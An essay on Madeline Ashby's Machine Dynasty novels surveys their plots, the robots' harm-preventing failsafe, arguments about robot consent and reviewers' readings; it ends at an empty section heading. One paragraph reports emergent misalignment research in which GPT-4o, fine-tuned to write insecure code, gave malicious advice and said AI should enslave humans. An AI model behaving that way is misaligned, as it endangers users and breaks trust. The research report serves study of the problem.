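# Madeline Ashby's fiction and futurism on robots with failsafes

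## Madeline Ashby and the world of the Machine Dynasty novels

Madeline Ashby (born 1983) is a science fiction writer and consulting futurist who lives in Toronto. Her Machine Dynasty trilogy, *vN* (2012), *iD* (2013) and *reV* (2020), is about humanoid robots that copy themselves and have a failsafe that makes them break down if they harm a human or even see one come to harm. Ashby calls the robots vN, short for von Neumann machines, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself.

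Ashby grew up outside Seattle, graduated from Seattle University in 2005 and moved to Canada soon afterwards. In *Madeline Ashby*, a June 2020 interview in Locus, she recalls that at first she had no visa to work or study there and could legally only practise her craft. So she joined a writers' workshop. Her first master's degree, from York University in Toronto, covered Japanese animation, cyborg theory and fan culture. She told PSTD, a site that has also published her fiction, that the novelist Karl Schroeder, a fellow workshop member, pointed her to the programme for her second, in strategic foresight at OCAD University, also in Toronto. Strategic foresight means preparing organisations for several possible futures instead of predicting one. Her project there dealt with the future of border security, and she graduated with the programme's first class in 2011.

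Ashby writes in *Full Bio* that she began freelancing as a futurist the year she sold *vN*. Much of this work consists of scenarios and science fiction prototypes, which are short stories that organisations commission to explore how a technology might affect the people who use it. Her other novels include *Company Town* (2016), a noir about a bodyguard in a floating city around a defunct oil rig, and *Glass Houses* (2024). She also worked with Scott Smith on the foresight handbook *How to Future* (2020).

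### How the books came about

*vN* started as a short story. Ashby told PSTD that it was going to be about a man who discovers that his wife and daughter are machines, and what that meant for him as a person. She then realized that this was more or less a *Twilight Zone* plot, and that the better story was about the robots dealing with one another and "cutting the humans out of the conversation". In the finished novel, the man became Jack Peterson, who knows that his wife is a machine. The prologue is told from his point of view, and the book then shifts to that of his daughter Amy.

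Ashby pitched the unfinished novel to Angry Robot, then a new publisher, at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention in Montreal. She told Locus that the pitch was awful, half an hour of talk at a very loud party. Angry Robot bought the book anyway in June 2011, as the first of two, and later asked for a third. *vN* came out at the end of July 2012 and *iD* the following summer, but the third book, *reV*, took another seven years. The blogger behind *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review* (2020) remembers checking for a release date for about a year and giving up. Ashby finished *reV* in 2019 in Geneva, where she was attending the United Nations' AI for Good conference. She liked the coincidence of completing a book about AI at a conference about AI, in the city where Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. *reV* went on sale on 14 July 2020, and an omnibus of all three books followed within a month.

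Ashby's failsafe, which stops robots from hurting people, is roughly equivalent to the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under the first law, introduced with the other two in a 1942 story, a robot must not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second law requires it to obey human orders unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Unlike Asimov's law, the failsafe works as an involuntary reaction, without any reasoning.

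Ashby had Asimov in mind throughout, and what she called "the total absurdity of the Three Laws". She told PSTD that his robot stories are "programming story problems", riddles that never reached her emotionally. In *My Favorite Bit*, an essay on the omnibus, she describes her own books as robot novels that don't centre humans. Unlike many robots in fiction, hers already think of themselves as complete people and have no wish to become human. The debt to Asimov shows up mostly as jokes, such as the name "Isaac's Electronics" on the side of the truck that comes to take Amy's kind away.

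### New Eden Ministries

In the prologue of *vN*, reprinted in StoryBundle's *The Complete Machine Dynasty*, Jack explains that a church funded the vN. New Eden Ministries, a global megachurch in Washington State, believed that the Rapture was due at any minute. In this strand of evangelical belief, Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everybody else to face the Tribulation, a time of war and suffering on Earth. New Eden's leader, Pastor Jonah LeMarque, proposed to do something for the people left behind. To build companions for them, the church collected donations, bought real estate and put the proceeds into programmable matter, language processing and software for reading emotions. The companions must never hurt a human; Jack dryly says that hurting humans was the job of the Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

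The church's idea of companionship was at least partly sexual. StoryBundle's *iD* includes the novel's prologue, which is set in the years of prototypes and follows Derek, an engineer New Eden has hired. The church sends him home with a female prototype and a case of lingerie. When he tells its archbishops that the robots have serious faults, one answers that the machines are only for the Rapture anyway: "It's not like they're a piece of consumer technology."

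Members of New Eden's youth group brought a class action against LeMarque and many of his council for using the youngsters' bodies as models in a pornographic game. To pay the settlement, the church sold licences to the vN patents. LeMarque refused to part with the failsafe, saying that keeping it would prevent anyone from ever using the vN to hurt people. The judge who sentenced him remarked on the irony. Companies with no interest in the Rapture could now build and sell the robots, but the disgraced pastor's church still owned the failsafe, on which everybody's safety depended. According to Library Journal's review of *reV*, industry turned the vN into a mass-produced servant class.

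### Eating, growing and iterating

A vN has bones of graphene and titanium, muscles of carbon aerogel and a silicone skin. It feels no physical pain and is far stronger than the human it resembles, but it has to eat. Ashby's *vN (Excerpt)* (2012), the novel's sixth chapter, is set in a branch of the Electric Sheep, a restaurant chain that serves most dishes in two versions. The vN version of chicken and waffles has the same shape and texture as the human one but is made of aluminium ore. Robots who can't afford this food scavenge electronic waste from dumps, then pick the indigestible plastic out from under their skin and feed it to a recycling machine for small change.

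How fast a vN grows depends on how much it eats. The principal of Amy's school, who turns out to be a vN, reached her full size in a year. Amy still looks five at age five because Jack and her vN mother, Charlotte, keep her on a starvation diet so that her childhood can last as long as a human's. They mean it kindly, but it leaves her hungry all the time. A hungry vN's digestive acid builds up until it gets into the saliva, and Amy burns a hole in the school floor during a spitting contest.

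A vN that eats more than it needs for repair and growth makes another vN. Ashby calls this iteration, and uses the same word for the offspring. Male and female models can both do it. The parent carries the new robot in its abdomen and lifts it out when it is ready, which Ashby describes in one case as "Russian doll-style". Charlotte began in a junkyard, one of the few places where her mother could find enough raw material to replicate as well as repair herself. An iteration starts as a copy of its parent, but small differences appear, and Cory Doctorow noted in Boing Boing when *vN* was published that the robots had begun to evolve. All the vN descended from one model form a clade and share the same face and body, so Jack sometimes worries that when Amy is grown he will mistake her for Charlotte and kiss her at the door.

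Manufacturers designed many of the clades for particular work. Amy's clade began as nurses. Javier, the trilogy's other main robot, comes from a line of forestry workers with legs made for enormous jumps. By the time the story opens, vN wait on tables, staff snack stalls for the minimum wage, sell sex, and live with humans in marriages that the law doesn't recognize. Others sleep rough, and the authorities keep widening the vagrancy laws to deal with them.

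Marina Berlin, who reviewed *vN* for Strange Horizons, did not believe in this economy. She questioned why people would invent powerful, intelligent machines that can't harm them and then leave most of them to raid dumpsters. The question is fair, and Ashby answers only part of it. Jack and Charlotte hide from Amy the news about "millions of angry, jobless humans replaced by synthetics", so employers have evidently found plenty of uses for vN. Ashby doesn't spell it out, but a workforce that multiplies whenever it eats well would presumably outgrow the number of jobs sooner or later.

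### The three novels

What follows gives away all three plots, endings included.

Each book centers on a different robot. Amy is a clever, sheltered child of the suburbs. Javier is a drifter who leaves sons wherever he goes and has spent his life among humans he cannot refuse. Portia, who is Charlotte's mother and Amy's grandmother, can kill people, which no vN should be able to do. Ashby told PSTD that for Portia's voice she thought of Siân Phillips as Livia in the television series *I, Claudius*, a mother who regards her children as extensions of herself.

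In *vN*, Amy's grandmother Portia comes to Amy's kindergarten graduation in Oakland, kills a small boy and attacks Amy's mother, Charlotte. Amy runs to help, bites Portia and, after five years of hunger, cannot stop. She eats her grandmother alive and grows to adult size within moments. Portia survives as a partition in Amy's memory, where she taunts her and tries to take over her body. Amy has also looked at the dead boy without breaking down, so everyone now knows that her failsafe doesn't work. In custody she meets Javier, who is pregnant. The two escape, she helps him deliver his thirteenth son, and they lose and find each other more than once while guards collect every robot with her face for research. Scientists eventually capture Amy and hold her at a camp in Redmond, near Seattle, and Javier crawls through the ductwork to reach her. The ending can be pieced together from Ashby's recap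 at the start of *iD*. A huge mass of vN living under the sea absorbs Amy. She uses its combined processing power to rid herself of Portia, returns after three days and raises an island from the mass's body.

In *iD*, set a year later, Amy runs the island as a refuge for vN and lives there with Javier, who now tells the story. He asks her to remove his failsafe, and she refuses. That leaves him open to any human who wants to use it against him, and *Re-Read* (2021) makes clear that this is how his world falls apart. Michael M. Jones gives the fullest account of what comes next, in Reactor's *Cracking the Failsafe* (2013). Visitors to the island turn into invaders, Amy is apparently dead, Javier's children seem to be lost, and Portia is loose again. A backup of Amy exists somewhere, and Javier lies, steals and seduces his way towards it while facing both Portia and a human plot to wipe out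 the vN. His main plan, to seduce a man named Holberton who can get him to the backup, fails completely. Amy returns at the end anyway, so Kara.Reviews' *Review of iD* wonders how much the quest mattered.

***reV*.** Portia narrates nearly all of the last book. She no longer has a body and lives in the world's computer networks, where she casually kills people who annoy her. Amy, Javier and their children have moved to Mecha, which according to Salon Futura's *Rev* is an island in Nagasaki harbour where vN and humans are supposed to live side by side. Amy has begun to spread a patch that switches the failsafe off. (*REV*, a short notice on Ashby's own website, credits Portia with freeing the vN, but the longer reviews agree that the patch is Amy's.) Among the first robots freed are the staff of Hammerburg, a horror theme park where vN play vampires and visitors may stake them. They massacre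 the guests. Governments turn to LeMarque, by now in prison, who is said to have left a secret plan for disposing of his creations. Portia would rather kill the humans first. Amy wants to take all the vN to Mars, and her family does eventually leave Earth, although *ReV (Madeline Ashby)* (2021) found it unclear exactly how. The humans fare worse, and Portia announces as early as the second chapter that hers is the story of how she "destroyed humanity".

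## What the failsafe does, and why it undermines consent

The failsafe is a bodily reaction to human suffering. A vN first stutters and feels sick. If the harm continues, its memory corrupts itself, and eventually it dies. Ashby (2011) describes the reaction most fully in *The Education of Junior Number 12*, a short story set before the first novel. In it, Javier explains the failsafe to his twelfth son, comparing it to an allergy because a vN feels worse the longer it waits to respond. Both have just begun to feel it at a playground, where some older girls attacked a younger one. Javier covered his son's eyes and shut his own, but still felt ill, so he jumped out of his tree to stop the fight before it killed them both.

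### What sets it off

The failsafe responds to what a vN perceives, so it can start even when nobody has been harmed. Television for human adults flashes a small clockwork eye just before violent scenes to warn vN to look away. When Javier's son asks why their brains can't tell that the violence isn't real, Javier says they mostly can, but better safe than sorry. Cartoon violence doesn't trigger the failsafe, because the designers had no human response to it to simulate, and neither does violence against other vN. (Kara.Reviews describes a stricter rule in *iD*, under which vN can't watch simulated violence at all.) Imagining harm to humans can also trigger the failsafe. In *iD*, Javier warns Amy that raising a submarine too quickly might kill the people inside, and he starts to stutter halfway through the sentence, before either of them knows whether anyone is aboard.

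A cut finger would presumably count too, since Javier puts human blood on the list of things his son mustn't watch. It is less clear whether sadness counts. Javier scolds the girls at the playground until they cry, and reflects that this is fine because tears don't set off the failsafe. But in *vN* (2018), an essay on the first novel, the roboticist Robin Murphy takes the failsafe to cover psychological harm as well, so that vN feel compelled to make humans happy. Much of the argument about consent depends on whether Javier or Murphy is right.

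The failsafe also seems to prevent ordinary vN from causing pain that would do a person good. According to Murphy, the designers of the nursing models weakened the failsafe so that the robots could carry out amputations and other painful treatment. They would hardly have needed to if an ordinary vN could weigh pain now against health later. The failsafe also seems to ignore harm that appears later. Javier tells one woman that he can't hurt her in the moment, but that he isn't responsible for any lingering side effects.

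The human's wishes don't seem to matter either. The philosopher Tom Sorell raises this problem for Asimov in *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (Robohub, 2017). An older person may reasonably decide that a steep walk is worth the risk of a fall, but a care robot that respects the decision breaks the First Law, and a vN that respected it would risk its own life.

### Help or collapse

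Reviewers disagree about what the reaction makes a vN do. The podcast host Rob Wolf, in *Madeline Ashby, "ReV" (Angry Robot, 2012)*, writes that the robots must aid humans in distress or danger, or else self-destruct. Murphy describes a physical compulsion to help, and says the robot becomes ill if it can't. Joshua Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (47)*, writes that they black out at the sight of a human in pain. The playground scene is compatible with all of these reactions at different stages, but it also suggests that helping is mostly a way to make the sickness stop. Looking away is another way, and Javier tries it first. Reactor's reviewer remarks that Javier saves a human in *iD* because inaction would kill him, not because he is a good person. A vN that could neither stop an accident nor look away would presumably collapse without helping the victims.

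Nausea doesn't explain one scene in the short story very well. Javier is teaching his son to jump when the boy starts slipping off a roof and loose tiles fall near a human girl called Abigail. Before anything hits her, something in Javier "switched over", and he hurries her out of the way while his son crashes to the ground behind him. *iD* describes a second function of the failsafe, which "guaranteed his affection for and protection of humans".

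The characters argue about the affection. Shari, the human who manages the Electric Sheep restaurant in *vN*, tells Amy that vN can't help loving humans, however badly humans behave. Amy disagrees, saying that the failsafe is different from love and that "it just makes us sick". But Amy's own failsafe doesn't work, so she is describing something she has never felt. Javier, whose failsafe does work, says that he loves all humans equally because "It's priority programmed." By *iD*, Amy's view is closer to Shari's, and she tells Javier that without a failsafe she doesn't understand what's so great about humans.

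### Next to the Three Laws

A vN simply reacts, but Asimov's robots have to work out what their laws require, and his plots come from their getting stuck. In "Runaround", the story that introduced the laws, a robot on Mercury is fetching a chemical for two astronauts when it gets caught between their order and a danger to itself, and goes round in circles. In Robohub's retelling, the astronauts solve the problem by risking their own lives. This brings in the First Law, which forbids letting humans come to harm, and resolves the robot's conflict.

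Ashby uses the same trick but puts the reader on the robot's side. When Javier was small he spent time in jail, where the humans attacked each other to trigger his failsafe. The trick was an ingenious solution in Asimov, but here it is torture, which helps explain why Ashby calls the laws absurd. Asimov might not have minded, since Murphy points out that he wrote the laws to sound reasonable and go wrong, so that he would never run out of stories.

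None of the failsafe's triggers corresponds to the Second Law, obedience. Javier refuses when Abigail asks him to teach her to shoplift, and he argues at length with her mother, Brigid. Murphy thinks the need to obey arises indirectly. Carrying out an order makes the human happy, so a robot with a built-in need to make humans happy "feels intense pressure" to obey any of them. Marina Berlin, in Strange Horizons, noticed the same tendency in Javier but complained that Ashby never explains why a robot that can't bear human suffering would do as humans say, a gap Murphy's account would fill.

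The failsafe is enforced through the Third Law, self-protection, because a vN looks after humans to stay alive. But the vN loses the ability to defend itself. When Brigid slaps Javier, he lies there and wonders what it would be like to be able to defend himself. On Amy's island, he lands feet first on the face of an invading vN and enjoys hitting back for once. In *vN*, after Portia has killed a child, a guard reports that the robots who share her face are all turning themselves in: "You open up the truck and they just march right in."

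### The consent argument

Ashby told Wolf that the failsafe "became a way to talk about free will and consent". Murphy makes the case mostly through questions. Will a robot move in with you, or sleep with you, because not doing so would distress you? What is the difference between having to obey and having an urge to, when the urge is hardcoded? Set out as an argument, her reading runs like this:

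1. The failsafe compels a vN to prevent human distress.
2. Refusing what a human wants causes that human distress.
3. So a vN is under pressure to agree, whatever it wants itself.
4. So its agreement shows nothing about what it wants.

Saying yes shows what someone wants only if they would have said no had they felt differently. If a vN says yes either way, it may well want what it agrees to, but nobody can find out by asking, and the vN may not be sure itself.

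In the books, this leads to sexual abuse. Humans rape and exploit vN, including vN with the bodies of children, and the law doesn't treat this as a crime against the robot. In *vN* one abuser says that robots keep him from hurting real children, which assumes that he isn't harming the robots. Murphy calls this material disconcerting but appropriate. Berlin thought that Ashby overdid it, since paedophiles seem to be almost the only people in the novel who have found a use for vN. That is a fair complaint about the society Ashby describes, but it doesn't refute the reasoning, because someone who doesn't want to be refused has good reason to look for a partner that can't refuse.

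### Javier's case

For Strange Horizons, the most chilling case in the first novel is a woman who became Javier's lover and later sold one of his sons to a paedophile. Javier could not stop her, or even stop loving her. Berlin concludes that his programming made him feel that whatever the woman did was right. The short story, which tells of a very similar betrayal, suggests something worse, that Javier's judgement is sound but he can't act on it. He knows that Brigid is lying about where his son is, and it occurs to him that a human man might want to hit her. But humans "were built to protect their own, and he was not", so he shrugs, agrees with her and coaxes the truth out of her later.

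His designers also made him enjoy complying, up to a point. *Re-Read* observes that this lets Ashby separate consent from enthusiastic consent, which requires an eager yes. *iD* describes Javier's pleasure as an algorithm that depends entirely on the other person's reactions, so his eagerness is no better evidence of consent than his yes. *Re-Read* also connects his treatment with the way people sexualize Latinos, since his designers gave him a Latino body.

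Amy sees the problem and won't sleep with Javier, "Because you can't choose." The failsafe affects him even though she is a robot too, because she was raised among humans and has so many human habits that what Ashby calls his "Turing process", the part of him that recognizes humans, identifies her as human. (Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation.) Javier admits to himself that she has a point, and he asks her to take the failsafe out so that he can choose her again "free and clear".

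Amy refuses, and Kara.Reviews notes that she hedges about why, citing consent. Her reasoning may be that if Javier's yes counts for nothing in bed, it's not obvious why it should count when he asks somebody to rewrite his mind. But the failsafe pushes him to please humans. It would hardly prompt him to ask for its own removal, least of all from someone he perceives as human and who plainly hates the idea. His request is therefore better evidence of what he wants than any number of wishes the failsafe encourages. Amy's refusal also keeps him in the condition she objects to. She doesn't apply her principle consistently, either. When the invaders land, she knocks out everyone on the beach, including Javier, without asking, and he is quick to point out the double standard.

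### Does the argument hold?

An obvious reply is that nobody chooses their own desires, and Javier likes to make this argument. In the first novel, according to Kara.Reviews' *Review of vN*, he accepts that his emotions are simulated but says that human emotions are too, with chemicals. In the short story, he tells his son that Brigid couldn't help losing her temper because hormones and glands control what humans do, whereas he had made a choice.

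Ashby's case doesn't depend on humans being fully free. Glenn quotes her on the "increasing evidence that self-awareness among organic humans is an illusion". She drew a more modest distinction for PSTD, that people don't choose whom they love but do have a say in how they act on it, and that Javier lacks this say. This needs some qualification, because Javier often leaves people, though he leaves them for other humans, in what Ashby called a "loop of toxic relationships".

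She seems right that the ability to act against a desire matters more than where the desire came from, but the origin matters too. When his son asks why vN exist, Javier's private answer is "To be used." The people who gave him his love of humans did it to benefit other humans, not him, which is a reason to be suspicious of it that doesn't apply to a desire somebody happens to be born with.

The premise about distress is harder to defend. If the failsafe compelled vN to prevent every kind of unhappiness, Javier could not have made the girls at the playground cry or turned down Abigail. He also stands beside Brigid at her front door, aware that his looks are making her ex-husband miserable, and feels no ill effects. But when Brigid tells him how much her ex-husband's gloating hurts, he gives in and puts off the search for his missing son. Ashby doesn't say whether that is the failsafe or ordinary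 tact. Murphy herself finds the world-building scattered and the characters' motives often inconsistent, so it may be too much to expect a single rule to explain Javier's behavior.

Not every refusal causes distress, and some people would rather hear an honest no. A human who wants love freely given can't be sure of getting it from a vN. Javier finds that his human partners always eventually ask about the ones before them, as if they were "programmed to ask the question".

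But a weaker version of the argument survives. Suppose that only physical harm sets off the failsafe. Anyone who wants something from a vN can then threaten to hurt himself or somebody else, much as the humans in the jail did. The robot can't fight back or push past a person it might injure, so it can refuse but can't enforce its refusal. Since Javier does sometimes refuse people, his agreement is some evidence that he is willing, but it is very weak evidence when the other person wants the thing badly and he knows it.

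### Whose duty, and who is human?

In 2009, long before she wrote about Ashby, Murphy and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, proposed an alternative to the Three Laws that made people responsible for safety. Under the first law, humans may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to humans as appropriate for their roles. The third gives it enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and obeys the other two laws. Woods complained in the university's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot".

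These laws would let a robot refuse some orders. It could ignore a hacker, or tell someone who exceeds his authority to get a superior to confirm the order. The laws would also have held New Eden and the companies that licensed its patents responsible for how they deployed the robots, instead of letting them use the failsafe as an excuse. But Murphy and Woods were writing about machines without wishes of their own. The orders their robot may refuse depend on the role of the person giving them, so the laws would do little to protect a vN whose abuser is its husband or adoptive father.

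They also doubted that a real robot could follow the First Law, since robots can't reliably recognize humans or tell what they intend. Ashby gives Javier the same weakness. His Turing process has to identify humans before the failsafe can protect them. It misidentifies Amy, and, as PSTD's interviewer noticed, clowns confuse it completely.

Many science fiction stories have humans who can't tell robots from people, but Ashby told Wolf that she had seen very few about robots "who are the ones judging what a human being actually is". In her essay on the omnibus, she says her own robots struggle to decide "whether humans are humane enough to live". As long as the failsafe works, their decision makes no practical difference. Javier has to protect whoever looks and sounds human to him, including the people who hurt him in jail.

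## How the failsafe fails, and what freed robots do

The failsafe first breaks in Amy's clade, probably because the clade began as nurses, whose work involves causing pain. Murphy and Salon Futura both say the nursing models needed special programming to do this. Murphy adds that the designers weakened the failsafe after a disaster, perhaps the Cascadia earthquake that Shari, the restaurant manager, mentions in *vN*.

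In Murphy's account, the nurses stayed in service after the emergency. Over the years they received upgrades and third-party modifications, and rewrote some of their own code. Eventually Portia found security holes she could exploit, and reduced what remained of the failsafe to a nagging voice that no longer made her ill.

Near the start of *iD*, Ashby tells the story differently. "Kinky hackers" broke the failsafe in some of the nursing vN, who escaped domestic life for the deserts of the American Southwest, led by Portia. Ashby doesn't mention a weakened failsafe or a nagging voice in this passage. Both versions can be true if the hackers supplied some of Murphy's third-party modifications. The word "kinky" suggests that they wanted robots able to hurt willing partners, and nursing vN, who could already bear to cause some pain, would have been a natural choice.

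Ashby's own text supports the nursing origin and the tampering. The claim that the failsafe was weakened comes from two reviewers, who broadly agree, and only Murphy mentions the nagging voice. The accounts also differ on who frees Portia. Murphy and Salon Futura say she frees herself, while in *iD* humans free her for their own amusement.

The fault then passes down the family. In *Runaway Robot*, the reviewer James Nicoll explains that an iteration inherits its parent's design and basic programming but none of its memories, so one faulty robot makes the whole clade suspect. In *iD* the fault seems to be inherited less reliably. Portia had to "cultivate the bug" by repeatedly making copies and selecting among them, and only Charlotte turned out as she wanted. Charlotte ran away when she realized that Portia had killed "all her iterations", and later had Amy in Oakland. If selection was necessary,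 some of the robots who share Amy's face may have working failsafes, which would help explain why they walk obediently into the guards' trucks.

The authorities in Ashby's first novel don't know what broke the failsafe. Harold, the guard who comes for Amy at the Electric Sheep, admits this and says that the clade needs studying until somebody finds out. Shari thinks she can tell a safe robot from a dangerous one. When Amy offers to go quietly, Shari says "that's her failsafe talking" and concludes that Amy must be in working order. In fact Amy has chosen to go because she hopes that the specialists in Redmond can repair Javier's injured son, and Portia is threatening from inside her head to turn the restaurant into a slaughterhouse.

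The nurses resemble real AI models that show what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's conduct far beyond the task, though Ashby doesn't make this comparison herself. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and Nature published a version of their work in January 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, or declared that AI should enslave humans. The wider change did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A nurse's permission to cause pain also depends on what the pain is for, and in Portia it extends beyond that purpose. However, a vN has a single hard-wired reflex, and breaking it removes a restraint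 without adding a wish to hurt anyone, whereas the experiment changed the trained tendencies that today's models have instead of such a reflex.

### Portia, Amy and Javier

A vN without a failsafe can harm humans, but it may not want to, and it may not always be able to refuse them.

Portia can harm humans and wants to, and she refuses them everything. Marina Berlin, in Strange Horizons, interprets her motive as revenge for the abuse of vN. This fits a memory in *vN* in which Portia tells Charlotte that she has lived with humans so that Charlotte won't have to, and calls them "vermin". Ashby, however, told PSTD that Portia is profoundly vain and feeds her vanity by killing humans.

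Portia's broken failsafe has less to do with how she treats her own children, whom she regards as extensions of herself. The failsafe never protected robots from one another, so she could have killed her iterations even if hers had worked. Javier's failsafe works, and he still abandons his injured son in a junkyard. Kara.Reviews notes that Javier doesn't much care, since he can iterate again in a few months.

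Amy has plenty of opportunities to hurt people in *vN*, and Portia keeps pointing them out. When a customer takes Amy's hand to pray, Portia remarks that the human hand has twenty-seven bones and that breaking one would be enough. To avoid hurting anyone, Amy deliberately eats too little, so that Portia won't get far if she takes over their body, and dips her own hand in batter and hot oil to keep its repair systems busy for hours.

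Amy finds it hard to refuse humans. She pulls away from a boy who takes hold of her chin, but she puts up with customers who touch her when she bends over, because she needs two weeks' wages to reach her mother. Her need for money and fear of capture partly replace the failsafe in making her comply.

By *iD* Amy is less gentle. She doesn't kill for pleasure as Portia does, but she is prepared to kill. She has filled the children's part of her island with a flammable mist, and explains to Javier that a fire would destroy anything organic, while the vN children's skin would grow back. Any human who turned up there would be trespassing, she says. She admits that she isn't sure whether the submarine has people in it, then forces it to the surface. One of the invaders who emerge is a puppet, a vN body that a human operates remotely, and the operator screams for his colleagues to disconnect him.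 Amy has the sand swallow the puppet. When Javier's son asks whether the man is still alive, she says, "Not anymore." Ashby leaves it unclear whether Amy has killed him or only cut the connection.

Javier shows that a robot can start to choose before anyone frees it. Ashby told PSTD that he has always been conscious, but that in *iD* "he becomes conscious of himself and his own choices" and stops running on autopilot. Kara.Reviews saw less of this change, complaining that Javier's plans fail so regularly that he is "almost constantly reacting rather than acting". That is a problem in a book about learning to decide, although improvising after a plan fails takes more deciding than running on autopilot.

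Javier still can't refuse humans in *iD*, where their solution to Amy is to use his failsafe to compel him to kill her, as Nicoll describes in *Reviews by Contributor*. The failsafe is meant to stop robots from killing, but it can be used this way because it doesn't account for harm done to a robot.

Amy could perhaps have prevented this by removing Javier's failsafe when he asked. Besides worrying about consent, she eventually says she isn't ready to see all his memories, including those of everyone he has ever slept with, which rewriting him would involve. Javier finds it strange that his "favourite killer robot" is jealous. Kara.Reviews suggests a more serious objection, that someone who could reprogram a partner might turn him into a killer. But removing the failsafe would only have made Javier able to kill, and whether he did would have depended on what he wanted.

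### Upbringing against programming

Amy and Portia share a design and a fault, so upbringing is the obvious explanation for their differences. Glenn calls *vN* a story about "parenting-as-programming" and how one might overcome it. Amy's father told her stories about coexistence, and Berlin observes that she wants to believe them, whereas Portia has seen the real world and thinks it is past saving. But Amy also had little reason to hate anybody before the story begins. In *iD*, after a year that included a manhunt and a prison, she tells Javier she is "angry about everything". Her good home may have helped partly by keeping her away from people who would have mistreated her.

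Charlotte is harder to explain by upbringing. Her mother, Portia, kept her underground, taught her to despise humans and valued her above her other iterations. Despite that teaching and her programming, Charlotte went to live with a human and raised a daughter who tries not to hurt people.

A good parent can also teach what the failsafe leaves out. Javier's son, whose failsafe works, has watched a video of Amy eating Portia and thinks it was wonderful. Amy tells him that she attacked Portia because she was angry and scared, and that it was a mistake. He would never have learned from his failsafe to hesitate before hurting another robot. Amy had already given him a better example by looking after him for weeks when he was a crashed, motionless baby whom Javier had left behind.

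Upbringing can also reinforce obedience. The abuser Amy meets at the Electric Sheep has two adopted vN daughters, who pray with him and comfort him about losing his job. If their failsafes broke, they might well stay with him out of habit and affection.

Kara.Reviews wonders whether Amy is the exception and the other vN "aren't really ready to be free", partly because Javier cares so little about his son in the first book. Javier seems to be poor evidence for this, because he isn't free, and his coldness shows only that a robot designed to love humans can still not care about its own children. By *iD* he is playing with his grandson, and when he wakes after Amy has knocked out everyone on the beach, he worries about his sons, who are still lying limp around him.

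### From one family to all vN

In *iD*, the fault stays mostly within Amy's family, but everybody else has reason to worry about it. Amy has begun designing a daughter, and Nicoll points out that any iteration of hers will have the same fault. Nearly every clade has members on Amy's island, and many of the youngest have never met a human.

In *vN*, the authorities pursue only Amy's clade and collect its members at the camp in Redmond. Berlin found this reaction far too mild. She argued that if a robot can lose its failsafe for no apparent reason, people ought to panic about all robots, yet they let other models carry on as usual. She overlooks the trucks but is right about the other clades, because officials who don't know the cause can't know that it affects only the nurses. Ashby's humans are more curious than frightened. Shari hires Amy because a Portia's face brings in customers, and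 a teenager goes around photographing the model "while they're still around". In *iD*, people become more hostile, and Michael M. Jones, reviewing the book for Reactor, describes a world where they consider genocide an acceptable answer to disobedience.

In *reV*, Amy's patch frees vN outside her family. A vN that inherits its freedom starts without its parent's memories, but the patch frees existing robots, who remember what humans have done to them. According to Library Journal, contaminated food overrides the failsafes at Hammerburg, the horror theme park, so the staff presumably swallow the patch with their meals. Guests there can stake or behead vampires and burn village women as witches. Salon Futura points out that all of this kills vN and that the park needs rapid iteration to replace them, so the staff have an obvious motive when they turn on the guests.

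The massacre makes life worse for the freed robots. *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review* notes that humans hunt them even harder because of the control they have just gained. In prison, LeMarque can bargain with Project Aelph, his supposed plan for getting rid of the vN. Amy works secretly on the move to Mars. Portia has reached an uneasy truce with the family that lets her talk to everyone except Amy. She doubts that the ships will be ready before the humans find a weapon.

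The same reviewer reads the ending as siding with Portia on at least one point, that getting away isn't enough because the persecution would only happen again. Portia's boast about destroying humanity continues, "And saved the world." According to the publisher's description of *reV*, the Rapture for which New Eden built the vN "finally comes to pass". If so, the roles are reversed. The church made the robots to look after the people left behind on Earth, but in the end Amy and her family go up into the sky and leave the humans to their Tribulation.

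### Liberation story or warning

Most of the reviewers read the trilogy as a story about slaves getting free. Jones calls the vN slaves to their programming, and Nicoll thinks them worse off than human slaves, who at least keep their own thoughts. Salon Futura finds it hard not to believe that Portia is right, and hopes the books will make people think about how they treat other species and one another. All three books are told mostly from robots' points of view, which favours this reading.

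The trilogy also works as a warning about unsafe machines. The vN are strong, they copy themselves, and everyone's safety depends on one mechanism that hackers can break and officials can't diagnose. Nicoll adds that leaving such robots anywhere they can replicate unobserved is a bad idea. The designers limited how fast the vN grow, but he expects them to become a significant part of Earth's ecosystems much sooner than the humans in the book anticipate.

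The two readings are more compatible than they might seem. At Hammerburg, the robots who kill the guests are the ones whom guests have been killing for fun, while Charlotte and the young Amy, who also have no working failsafe, live peacefully in Oakland. On this view, the danger came from mistreating powerful beings and counting on a reflex to stop them from hitting back. But the boy Portia kills at the kindergarten had done nothing to her, and in *reV* she murders strangers because it cheers her up. Her grievances are real, but they don't explain these killings, and one Portia loose in the world's networks is dangerous even if the other vN behave well.

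A stronger case for the humans might have tested these readings harder. Kara.Reviews found the antagonists of *iD* flimsy, so the people who want to wipe out the vN are easy to dismiss. Jones called the novel "refreshingly thoughtful" but thought its story dragged and wandered. The review *ReV (Madeline Ashby)* liked how well thought out the last book's ideas are, and enjoyed Hammerburg and the chapters on Javier's past, but found the mixture of Portia's narration, flashbacks and documents from the future fragmented. *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review* did not share that complaint and thought Portia's casual killing made the book "downright funny", though it disliked an epilogue in which a character abruptly returns.

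Salon Futura's reviewer had reservations about how Ashby resolves the impasse she had created between Portia's war and Amy's hope of peace, but admired the "wonderful spanner" she throws into the works. The reviewer also doubted that relations between humans and vN could have a solution, any more than relations among humans do.

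## Ashby's foresight work and her views on real AI and robots

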